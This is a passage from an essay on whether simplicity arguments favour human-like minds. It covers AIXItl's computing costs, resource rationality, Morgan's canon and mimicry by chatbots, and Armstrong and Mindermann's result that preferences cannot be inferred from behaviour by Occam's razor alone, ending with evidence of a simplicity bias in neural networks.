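### AIXItl

The 432-bit figure is for a planner that already has a way to predict the world. An agent that has to find one by trying out programs needs much more computing time, as AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, shows. AIXItl limits the length of the programs it considers to $l$, the time each may take per cycle to $t$, and the length of proofs to $l_P$.

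Each program that AIXItl considers is a complete policy. In every cycle it outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. A program could be chosen because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. It first generates every string of $l_P$ bits, checks which are valid proofs of this property, and keeps the programs they apply to, provided these are no longer than $l$ bits. In each cycle it then runs each remaining program for up to $t$ steps and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

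Hutter proves that AIXItl's own estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has such a proof. Apart from a fixed part, the length of its code grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. But *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* gives its running time as being of the order of

$$2^{l} \cdot t \ \text{ per cycle}, \qquad l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P} \ \text{ to set up}$$

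With $l$ at only 1,000 bits and $t$ at a billion steps, one decision takes about $10^{310}$ steps.

Under $Kt$, the factor $2^l$ adds $l$ bits, as many as it would take to write out one of the longest programs that AIXItl considers. Finding a million-bit program by trying all of them therefore saves no bits compared with including the program from the start. The set-up adds to the penalty, because Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. A logarithmic time penalty can thus cancel the advantage of a very short agent if the agent is short because it leaves all the useful content to brute-force search.

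The guarantee has gaps too. AIXItl ignores any program that can't prove a good estimate of its reward, even if the program acts well. Programs also have to take over from each other mid-plan, which Hutter compares to continuing somebody else's game of chess.

### What a hard limit does

With a logarithmic penalty, an agent can make up for any running time if its program is short enough. A hard limit instead excludes every program that doesn't answer within a fixed number of steps, then compares the lengths of the rest.

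Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates how high such a limit could be. A physical system's energy limits how fast it can change state, and therefore how many elementary operations it can perform per second. From this, Lloyd finds that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits since the Big Bang. The planner's $10^{130}$ sequences are ten billion times too many to have been examined one by one, so even with the whole universe as its computer, it could have looked only 92 steps ahead. Lloyd also estimates that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed roughly $10^{31}$ operations, enough for 23 steps.

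The table compares three agents, assuming that the human-like agent takes $2^{50}$ steps per decision and that AIXItl's limits are just large enough to include programs like the human-like agent. The 10,000 bits for AIXItl's code is an illustrative figure, and the table omits AIXItl's set-up time.

| | Exhaustive planner | AIXItl | Human-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
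| Steps per decision | $2^{432}$ | $2^{1{,}000{,}050}$ | $2^{50}$ |
| Length plus log of time ($Kt$) | 10,432 | 1,010,050 | 1,000,050 |
| Twice the length plus log of time (Schmidhuber) | 20,432 | 1,020,050 | 2,000,050 |
| Decides within $10^{120}$ steps | no | no | yes |

Only the human-like agent meets the hard limit on computing time, so imposing that limit reverses the ranking. Some hard limit is clearly appropriate for a claim about which minds could exist and act in a universe like ours, because a short program doesn't help a creature that would take longer than the age of the universe to notice a falling rock.

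The hard limit rules out exhaustive search, but an agent with one goal doesn't have to search exhaustively. If somebody could write a fast planner for the coin collector in 500,000 bits, the agent would meet the limit and still be half as long as the human-like agent. We don't know how long the shortest fast planner is, and nobody can currently prove that it has to be long. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* points out that computer scientists don't know whether P equals PSPACE, that is, whether every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory can also be solved in a moderate amount of time. Most think the answer is no. If it were yes, there would be fast methods for many planning problems that now seem to require enormous searches.

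### Simulating physics on a clock

The 930-bit description of a person, made up of the laws of physics and an address, also ignores running time. If simulating the universe so far takes $10^{120}$ operations, the time adds

$$\log_2 10^{120} \approx 399 \text{ bits}$$

and the total rises to about 1,330. This is still far shorter than a genome. However, Lloyd's figure is the minimum for a quantum computer, which can represent quantum states directly. On an ordinary computer, the obvious method is to store a number for every combination of values that the quantum bits could have. For $10^{90}$ quantum bits this means $2^{10^{90}}$ numbers, and just writing them down would add about $10^{90}$ bits to $Kt$. Zador's list of every connection in a brain, at $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, is tiny by comparison.

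Nobody has proved that an ordinary computer needs anything like this long. A rougher simulation might also be enough, since the evolution of some human-like species may not depend on most of the quantum details. We therefore don't know whether the time penalty for generating a mind from physics is a few hundred bits or an astronomical number. Like the bits that specify the physical laws, the penalty largely cancels out if we describe both agents through physics.

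The speed prior could shorten the address as well. Most of an address's length comes from chance events. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* predicts that events that look random, such as when a neutron decays, are the output of a short and fast program. If so, the address would not have to record each event. This prediction goes against mainstream physics and there is no evidence for it, though the paper suggests that nobody may have looked systematically.

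The effect of a hard time limit depends on whether it applies to the time an agent takes to act or the time taken to make it. A limit on acting time does not exclude agents that took a long time to make. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human brain, but the brain can decide to jump out of the way in under a second.

### Whether a bounded agent needs human shortcuts

Theories of rational action usually specify the best action. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an alternative called bounded optimality, which specifies the algorithm an agent with limited computing power should use to choose its actions. Cognitive scientists who apply this to people call it resource rationality. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) recounts how he replaced the search for the best option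 with one that stops as soon as an option is good enough.

This research gives some support to the view that bounded resources favour human-like minds. Psychologists tend to see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that both the errors and the versatility come from having little computing power, which forces people to use rules of thumb but has also made them good at deciding what to think about. Limited computing power may also explain why people often neglect base rates, for example by ignoring how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test. According to *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), there is some evidence that people make such mistakes because they estimate probabilities from a small number of imagined cases. An artificial agent that saved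 time in the same way might make the same mistakes.

Hutter gives a reason why a bounded agent might need drives as well as rules of thumb. A robot that learns everything from experience may work perfectly until its battery runs out, when it is too late to learn to recharge, so it needs some built-in abilities to survive. Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards tied to the state of their organs, and often a protected childhood. A robot with an urge to recharge whenever its battery is low has something like hunger, even if its designer only wanted it to collect coins.

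But the mathematics of resource rationality does not mention human beings. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines the best heuristic $h$ for a brain $B$ in an environment $E$ as the one that maximises expected utility minus the expected cost of the time and resources it uses:

$$h^{\star} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \big(\, \mathbb{E}[\,u(\text{result}) \mid h, E, B\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\text{cost} \mid h, E, B\,] \,\big)$$

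where $H_B$ contains only the heuristics that this brain can carry out. Changing the brain or the environment can change the answer. Suppose a careful method takes ten seconds and earns 100 points, a quick rule takes one second and earns 90, and each second costs two points. The quick rule wins by 88 to 80. A machine that runs both a thousand times faster pays almost nothing for time, and should use the careful method. So should the original brain if it moves somewhere that the quick rule earns only 50.

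Human shortcuts suit a creature with slow neurons that lives in groups, gets ill and has to raise children. Fear of snakes saves time where there are snakes. Guessing what others are thinking is useful around other people, and *Satisficing Mentalizing* looks for ways to do it with simplified models because the full calculation takes too much computation. An agent that lives alone on the sea floor could face equally tight limits on its computing power and need neither shortcut. Other animals are evidence for this. They too have limited knowledge, time and computing power, as *Unifying Decision-Making* (2018) points out, but most of them have minds quite unlike ours. Hutter notes that simpler animals depend more on reflexes and humans on years of safe childhood, and he expects robot designers to have the same range of options.

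It is also unclear how many human habits are good responses to limited resources. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) presents cognitive biases as an optimal trade-off between the demands of a task and the mental effort it takes. However, an analyst who is free to choose how much effort each mental operation takes can make almost any habit look optimal, so that effort needs to be measured independently. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) calculates what an agent with given cognitive limits would do and compares people's decisions with that benchmark. This allows for human quirks that the limits do not explain, which a designer working under the same limits would have no reason to copy.

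Limited resources also constrain an agent's planner more than its goal. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that in resource-rational models, the agent's utility function includes a penalty for thinking. The agent still maximises one quantity, and a coin collector could do the same by subtracting a penalty for computing time from the value of its coins. It would use rules of thumb, stop searching when a plan was good enough, and recharge when its battery was low, all to own more coins.

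Those shortcuts would make the coin collector's program longer, but perhaps not by much. People learn many of their rules of thumb from experience, and an agent that can learn shortcuts does not need all of them in its original code. Even Hutter thinks that a practical system should start with special-purpose methods, probably including many for processing its perceptions and actions, but he does not list hunger, shame or friendship among them. A hard limit on computing time is a reason to expect real agents to be more complicated than an exhaustive planner, but the extra parts would be human-like only if the agent's body, surroundings and history were similar to ours.

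## Whether the simplest explanation of behaviour is a human-like mind

People who meet an actual creature know how it behaves, which the comparisons so far left out. They have to infer its mind from that behaviour, and they can use what they already know about other minds.

### Animals that act like us

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. According to the philosopher Cameron Buckner, the canon was meant to correct for anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in animals that may not have them.

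The primatologist Frans de Waal appealed to simplicity to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) describes a chimpanzee called Georgia who fetches a mouthful of water when she sees visitors coming. She mingles with the other chimpanzees with her lips closed, for minutes if necessary, and sprays the visitors when they come near. Morgan's canon favours explaining this as a habit reinforced by the visitors' shrieks, but if a child did the same, we would say she had planned a trick. In a later book, quoted in Quartz's *What the study of animal emotions shows us about being human*, de Waal writes that the "simplest, most parsimonious view" is that related species that act alike have similar motives.

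Elliott Sober argues that the two sides count different things. Followers of Morgan's canon count the faculties a single animal would need, while de Waal counts changes in a family tree. If humans and chimpanzees both plan their tricks, the ability may have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If only humans plan theirs, the two lineages arrived at the same behaviour by different mechanisms, which takes at least two changes. This reasoning is weaker for distant relatives such as parrots, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 300 million years ago.

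In terms of description length, Morgan's canon is roughly about $K(\text{chimpanzee})$, and de Waal's argument is about $K(\text{chimpanzee}\,|\,\text{human})$.

Morgan's canon also protects only against wrongly attributing human traits to animals, not against wrongly denying them. De Waal calls the rejection of real similarities between humans and animals "anthropodenial", as the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin* explains. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call the wrongful denial of human traits "anthropectomy". Buckner adds that we tend to judge animals by an exaggerated idea of what humans typically do.

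### Machines that imitate us

De Waal's argument does not extend to a chatbot that apologises like a person, since the two have no common ancestor. They apologise alike because engineers trained the chatbot on what people write.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) analyse this kind of likeness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They discuss consciousness, but the analysis also applies to other faculties. In mimicry, a model has a visible feature that normally indicates some further trait, and a mimic has a similar feature because of how a third party reacts to the resemblance. For example, gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and sound like rattlesnakes, which keeps predators away. This explains the tail-shaking without supposing that gopher snakes are venomous. Similarly, a toy says "hello" when a child switches it on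 because children understand the word, and we don't need to suppose that the toy wants to greet anyone.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin their training by learning to match human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that if people had written different things about the same world, the models would produce different things too. They conclude that we can't infer from a model's human-sounding output that it has whatever produces such output in people, though they don't conclude that the model lacks it. The obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, and a mimic might have no easier way to convince a demanding enough audience. Later training can also reward a model for correct answers or for achieving goals, so that it no longer only mimics human text.

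The simplest explanation of a toy that says one word of greeting is that it plays a recording, which takes much less information to describe than a mind that wants to greet people. The simplest explanation of a chatbot is less clear, because no recording could cover every conversation. A short program that can continue any human conversation might have to contain a lot of information about how people think, but it could use that information to predict what people would say without having their drives.

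Some critics of AI testing go further and say that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless we have a theoretical reason to expect that ability. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this rule has an absurd consequence. For example, suppose a system has a 50% chance of having some feature that is necessary for understanding language, and half the systems with the feature understand language. The chance that the system understands language is then 25%. If we knew it had the feature, the chance would be 50%, and suppose passing a test would raise that to 80%. Under the critics' rule, passing must leave the chance of understanding at 25% when we don't know whether the system has the feature. The chance that it has the feature must then fall from 50% to 31%, since 80% of 31% is about 25%. Failing the test would therefore make the system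 more likely to have the feature.

Rushing's objection doesn't affect Schwitzgebel and Pober, who only say that a mimic's behaviour is not normally enough to establish that it has the trait. They would presume that a spaceship-flying alien is conscious, because nothing suggests that aliens modelled themselves on us. That presumption covers only consciousness. An alien could be conscious and have no sense of shame, and its ability to fly a spaceship would not be evidence either way.

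### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer from a person's behaviour and simplicity alone, without extra information such as ancestry or training history. They assume the observer already knows how the world responds to each action and the person's entire policy, so further observation would add nothing.

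The observer tries to split the policy into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. It gives every action in every state of the world a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair fits the policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

This form can describe both agents in the dispute. The simple agent has a general planner and a short $R$, while the human-like agent has a planner with many quirks and an $R$ that covers many drives.

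Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function $R$ fits every policy $\pi$, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$ will return $\pi$ when given $R$. The proof is trivial, as they say, but it means that we can't infer anything about what somebody wants from their behaviour until we assume something about how they plan. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

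The potential cost of guessing wrong is high. Define the regret of a policy as the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

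Suppose the helper has to press one of two buttons, one worth 1 point and the other −1. A helper that always presses the left button may miss 2 points. A helper that tosses a coin misses 1 point on average, half the worst case, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, already knew about milder gaps. Doubling every reward changes nothing that an ideal planner does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another gap, which remains even if the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. If $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state and $\beta$ is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one, then the reward

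$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. For example, we could add a bonus for entering the kitchen and a charge of matching value for being about to leave it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for more general sets of states and actions. Rewards that differ only in this way still recommend the same behaviour, provided that the world works as before. With an unknown planner, the rewards that fit can recommend opposite things.

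### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose Nora is always either at home or at a party, and in each place she can smoke or abstain. She abstains at home and smokes at parties. Most people who know her would say she wants to give up but is weak-willed in company. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four other explanations of the same behaviour, three of which they call "degenerate". The fourth reverses the explanation these people would give.

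| Pair | What Nora wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing: every reward is 0 | Ignores rewards, abstains at home and smokes at parties | Anything |
| Greedy, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | 1 for abstaining at home or smoking at parties, otherwise 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Leave her alone |
| Anti-greedy, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | −1 for abstaining at home or smoking at parties, otherwise 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Make her smoke at home and abstain at parties |
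| Intended, $(p, R)$ | 1 for abstaining, −1 for smoking | Takes the highest reward at home and the lowest at parties | Help her to abstain at parties |
| Reversed, $(-p, -R)$ | −1 for abstaining, 1 for smoking | Takes the lowest reward at home and the highest at parties | Offer her cigarettes at home |

All five fit perfectly, and no further observation of Nora could separate them, because each one predicts everything she does.

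As the greedy pair shows, it means little to say that a creature acts like a planner with a single goal. $R_\pi$ rewards Nora for doing whatever she does. The same trick lets us describe any creature as a perfect maximiser, by moving all the complexity of its behaviour into its goal. Calling something a simple agent is therefore informative only if its goal has to be short.

### Why the wrong explanations are short

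One might hope that the razor would rule out the contrived pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't do so by a large margin. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$. With $\pi$ available, it takes only a few more lines to write a planner that always returns $\pi$, or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner is a short loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best. So for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

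$$K(p_\pi, 0),\;\; K(p_g, R_\pi),\;\; K(-p_g, -R_\pi) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the longest of these conversions. The three degenerate pairs are therefore within $c$ bits of the shortest pair that fits.

The reversed pair is as short as the intended one for a different reason. Flipping the sign of every reward and having the planner flip it back changes nothing in the behaviour, and the instruction to do this is short. Repeating the operation restores the original pair, so

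$$|K(-p,-R) - K(p,R)| \le c$$

All of this assumes an ordinary programming language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could invent a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name.

Counting computing time made a large difference for exhaustive planners, but it doesn't help much here. The indifferent planner needs no more time than the policy itself. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action to find which one earns the reward, but with two actions this only doubles the time, which adds one bit to Levin's $Kt$. The paper also considers a stricter measure that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. If a planner can read the source code of its reward function, it can recognise a function of the form $R_\pi$, run $\pi$ once and output the same action, so the greedy and anti-greedy pairs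 remain simple under this measure too.

Some have suggested penalising only the complexity of the reward function, or only that of the planner. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners, so neither penalty rules out both pairs. Others would require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half, which would balance the complexity without making the explanation more sensible.

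### Whether the intended explanation is longer

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair, the one that matches human judgement, is much longer, and they give three reasons.

The first is that an accurate account of human biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to include how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

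The second reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People questioned about a well-known puzzle in decision theory disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one view of what counts as a mistake over the others requires information that is not in the policy.

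Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Economists often assume that people choose what they want, but somebody who fails an exam didn't necessarily want to fail.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, objected that even if all of this is true, the intended pair could still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for Nora's behaviour stores what she wants and runs a biased planner on it. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair, since they need the policy and the shortest way to produce it is to run $p$ on $R$. The extra wrapping would make each of them slightly longer than the intended pair. Kokotajlo calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. On this view, showing that human biases are complicated doesn't answer the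 objection, because human behaviour is complicated too, and what matters is whether the pair is any longer than the policy.

Some work supports the idea that rewards can shorten a description of behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in its modern form, as saying that the reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. For example, a table of a strong chess player's replies to every possible position would be enormous, but the aim of the game can be stated in a sentence. This works best for agents that plan well, because the planner in a description of a human must also reproduce every characteristic mistake.

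Armstrong answered by pointing to what can be calculated from the intended pair. Let $B$ be the function that states, for every situation, how far the person's choice falls short of the best one by their own lights. Anyone who has the intended pair, and knows how the world works, can calculate both $\pi$ and $B$. By the rule for the complexity of two objects together,

$$K(p,R) \;\ge\; K(\pi) + K(B\,|\,\pi^*) - c'$$

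where $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy and $c'$ is a constant. For the degenerate pairs, $B$ is trivial. The indifferent and greedy Noras never fall short, and the anti-greedy Nora gets it wrong every time. For the intended pair, $B$ is a long and irregular record of human error.

The disagreement is therefore about the size of $K(B\,|\,\pi^*)$. Suppose Nora faces 1,000 situations with two options each, and we already know what she does in all of them. There are $2^{1{,}000}$ possible lists of which choices were mistakes, each giving a pair that fits her behaviour. A list with no pattern adds 1,000 bits to the description, while one that can be summarised as "whenever she smokes at a party" adds only a few. Kokotajlo says that Armstrong assumes what he needs to prove, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended pair, we can read the mistakes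 off it with almost no extra bits. Armstrong grants that this is possible, but he takes the failure to find any simple way of deriving biases from behaviour as evidence against it.

It is fair evidence, though not very strong. Nobody has the shortest program for a human being's behaviour, so nobody has looked for the biases in it. Kokotajlo doesn't believe his own hypothesis. He expects a better theory to divide the brain into many parts, and thinks people will then argue about which parts count as preferences.

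Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not separate the intended pair from the reversed one. Kokotajlo says that similar complexity is very different from equal complexity, and he is right that a few bits matter under a universal prior. A few bits could be enough to eliminate the degenerate pairs if those pairs are the intended pair with extra code added. But the reversed pair doesn't need any extra code. "Takes the highest reward at home and the lowest at parties" is exactly as long as "takes the lowest reward at home and the highest at parties", and a program for a reward is usually about as long as a program for the corresponding penalty. If one is shorter, the difference probably reflects how somebody designed the programming language and isn't evidence about whether Nora likes cigarettes.

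### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argued that if this reasoning showed that Occam's razor can't find a human being's preferences, it would also show that the razor can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into laws and initial conditions, just as Armstrong and Mindermann split a policy into a planner and a reward. The physicists' split has degenerate versions too, such as laws that produce the actual history whatever the initial conditions are. These laws can use the real laws and initial conditions as a subroutine, so they are only slightly longer than the two combined. Kokotajlo thinks most philosophers of science would not accept an argument that rules out finding the laws of physics this way.

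Armstrong answers that physicists want predictions, so theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. The theory is silly, but using it would never lead an engineer into error. Explanations of a person's preferences, however, can predict the same behaviour and still lead to very different results when somebody acts on them, as Nora would find if her helper believed the reversed pair.

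Kokotajlo replied that physicists care about what would have happened if things had been different, as well as about predictions, and that the degenerate laws imply nothing would have changed. This is a good point, but the two cases differ. Physicists can observe the same laws at work from many starting points, for example by dropping one ball from a roof and another from a window. We only ever see Nora's planner working on Nora's own desires, because nobody can give her someone else's desires while leaving her habits of thought as they are.

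Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy, that the three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest pair, and that the reversed pair is within $c$ bits of the intended one. They do not prove that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate pairs, or calculate $c$ for any actual language. The machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published its reviews of an earlier version under the paper's title. One reviewer complained that the constants might be large, and that the paper made a strong and unjustified assumption that human biases are complex even given the policy. The same reviewer found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

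### When a goal explains more than a mechanism

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) address the easier question of whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal at all. They call a system an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve, and a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs. A falling stone is best treated as a device, because if we said it wants to reach the ground, we would have to explain why it takes a curved path. A thermostat could be either, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning is simpler to state than the long list of arbitrary-looking numbers that makes up its mechanism.

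They turn this into a calculation. Let $M_g$ be the probability that a mixture of possible agents gives to the observed actions, and $M_d$ the probability from a mixture of possible devices. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$\frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle can react only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible responses each, so there are $4^{24}$, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$, different devices without counting random errors. Described as an agent, the triangle wants one of the four balloons and usually takes a step that brings it closer. The averaging applies Occam's razor because there are so many possible devices that each gets little weight. A device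 description therefore has to fit much better than one of the four goals to be preferred.

The experimenters moved the triangle themselves and calculated how well each description fitted. Their likelihoods imply the following odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
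| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another, if agents must keep one goal | Device | about $10^{12}$ to 1 |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | Agent | about $7 \times 10^{14}$ to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The path that changes direction shows how much the result depends on which kinds of mind the observer considers. An observer who only considers agents with one fixed goal would be almost certain that the triangle is a mechanism. One who also considers agents that can change goals would draw the opposite conclusion from the same path. Somebody who compared a human being only with a single-goal planner and a set of reflexes could make a similar mistake. The random path shows that the odds are only relative. Neither description predicts that path well, and the device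 description is favoured because it predicts it slightly better.

Orseau and colleagues avoid the degenerate pairs by assuming in advance that their agents plan almost perfectly, make errors at random, and can want only four things. If they had allowed every possible reward function, they would have included the one that rewards the triangle for running in circles. Giving long reward functions less weight would keep this one from easily becoming the favoured explanation, but the result would then depend on small differences in description length.

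Orseau and colleagues discuss a related problem with using a universal prior for devices. Some devices are interpreters that can run the code of any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter, in bits. The evidence for a goal could then never outweigh the device description by more than a fixed amount, however long the system pursued the goal. They suggest a speed prior, which penalises a device for doing all of an agent's planning.

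The method is a fair test of whether a creature has goals, but not of whether its mind is human-like. An agent in this sense is much closer to the coin collector than to a human being. Testing for human-like minds would require a third mixture, made up of agents with several drives, moods and systematic errors. This mixture would spread its probability over far more possibilities, so it would take a longer record of behaviour to favour it over the other two.

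### What observers have to assume

People can work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions include beliefs about what counts as a reasonable choice. Armstrong has said that the intended pair is simple only for someone with a human understanding of other minds. Nora's friends find "she wants to give up" the obvious explanation because they have wanted to do things and failed.

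The same assumptions make a human-like mind seem the simplest explanation for anything that behaves a little like a person. They are fairly reliable for other humans, and de Waal would say for chimpanzees too, because both share much of the observer's biology. The explanation is just as simple for a system that engineers trained to imitate people, but it is much less reliable.

Looking inside a system can help identify its goals when its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She has a strong hand, but Bob is behaving very confidently. She may want his money and call because she thinks her cards are better. Or she may want to win his affection by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice's decision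 comes from a program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she will probably win, she wants his money. If the program judges Bob's behaviour and calls when she will probably lose, she wants his affection. But this inference works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

Methods for inferring goals usually build in assumptions about planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a way for a robot to learn from a few demonstrations by inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do. The method treats the demonstrator as a planner with limited computing power and searches for a short program that describes the intent. This can work well if the assumed limits roughly match the demonstrator's, but otherwise the robot may mistake an effect of the demonstrator's limits for part of the goal.

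*Occam's razor is insufficient* concentrates on wants and planning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what agents might do when circumstances change if their beliefs about the world are also hidden from the observer. If Nora thinks that the cigarettes people offer her at parties contain no tobacco, she could want to give up smoking, have a perfectly strong will, and still behave just as before until somebody showed her the packet.

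## Which kind of agent a simplicity-biased training process finds

When a learning process produces an agent, the agent's probability depends on how easily that process finds it. Kolmogorov complexity matters only if the process favours short programs. AIXI has a one-line definition, but training cannot turn a neural network into AIXI, because no computer can run it. But training can easily produce an agent whose shortest program is very long, if the network already contains most of that program when training starts.

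We can describe the bias of a learning process without mentioning program length. Let $f$ be a function that a network might compute and $S$ a set of training examples. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(f\,|\,S) = \frac{P(S\,|\,f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that the network computes $f$ when its parameters are random. If training continues until the network makes no mistakes on the training examples $S$, then $P(S\,|\,f)$ is 1 for every function that fits $S$ and 0 for all others. The odds between two functions that fit $S$ are then the ratio of their priors. Experiments can show whether these odds favour simple functions.

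### A built-in razor in small networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, estimated the prior over functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits can form 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible lists. They gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Since $K$ is uncomputable, they estimated the complexity of each list with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which comes from a compression method based on repeated patterns.

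The probability that the random network computed a particular function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, much as under a universal prior. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random from all $2^{128}$ would almost always be complex.

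They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better on the test than guessing. The trained networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The altered network still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the probability of an average one, yet it did much worse on simple targets. A small change in the bias matters because of the number of complex functions. If the probability of a function falls as $2^{-0.8K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ grows as

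$$2^{K} \times 2^{-0.8K} = 2^{0.2K}$$

The network is then about a million times more likely to compute some function with a complexity of 120 bits than one with a complexity of 20 bits. Both versions of the network did badly on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly accurately by combining the prior with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. Most of the bias in this experiment was therefore present before training started. Networks that learned to classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs showed a similar pattern, although those tasks were too large for the full calculation.

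The experiment could have failed to show a simplicity bias, because Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined independently of the network. This makes it better evidence for such a bias than a theorem establishing only that probable functions have short codes. Carlsmith suspects that one theoretical result cited in this area is true of any probability distribution and so amounts to trivial simplicity.

A seven-bit function is very different from an agent because it has no memory and makes no plans. The prior also sums over all the parameter settings that compute the same function, so it ranks policies rather than the mechanisms that produce them.

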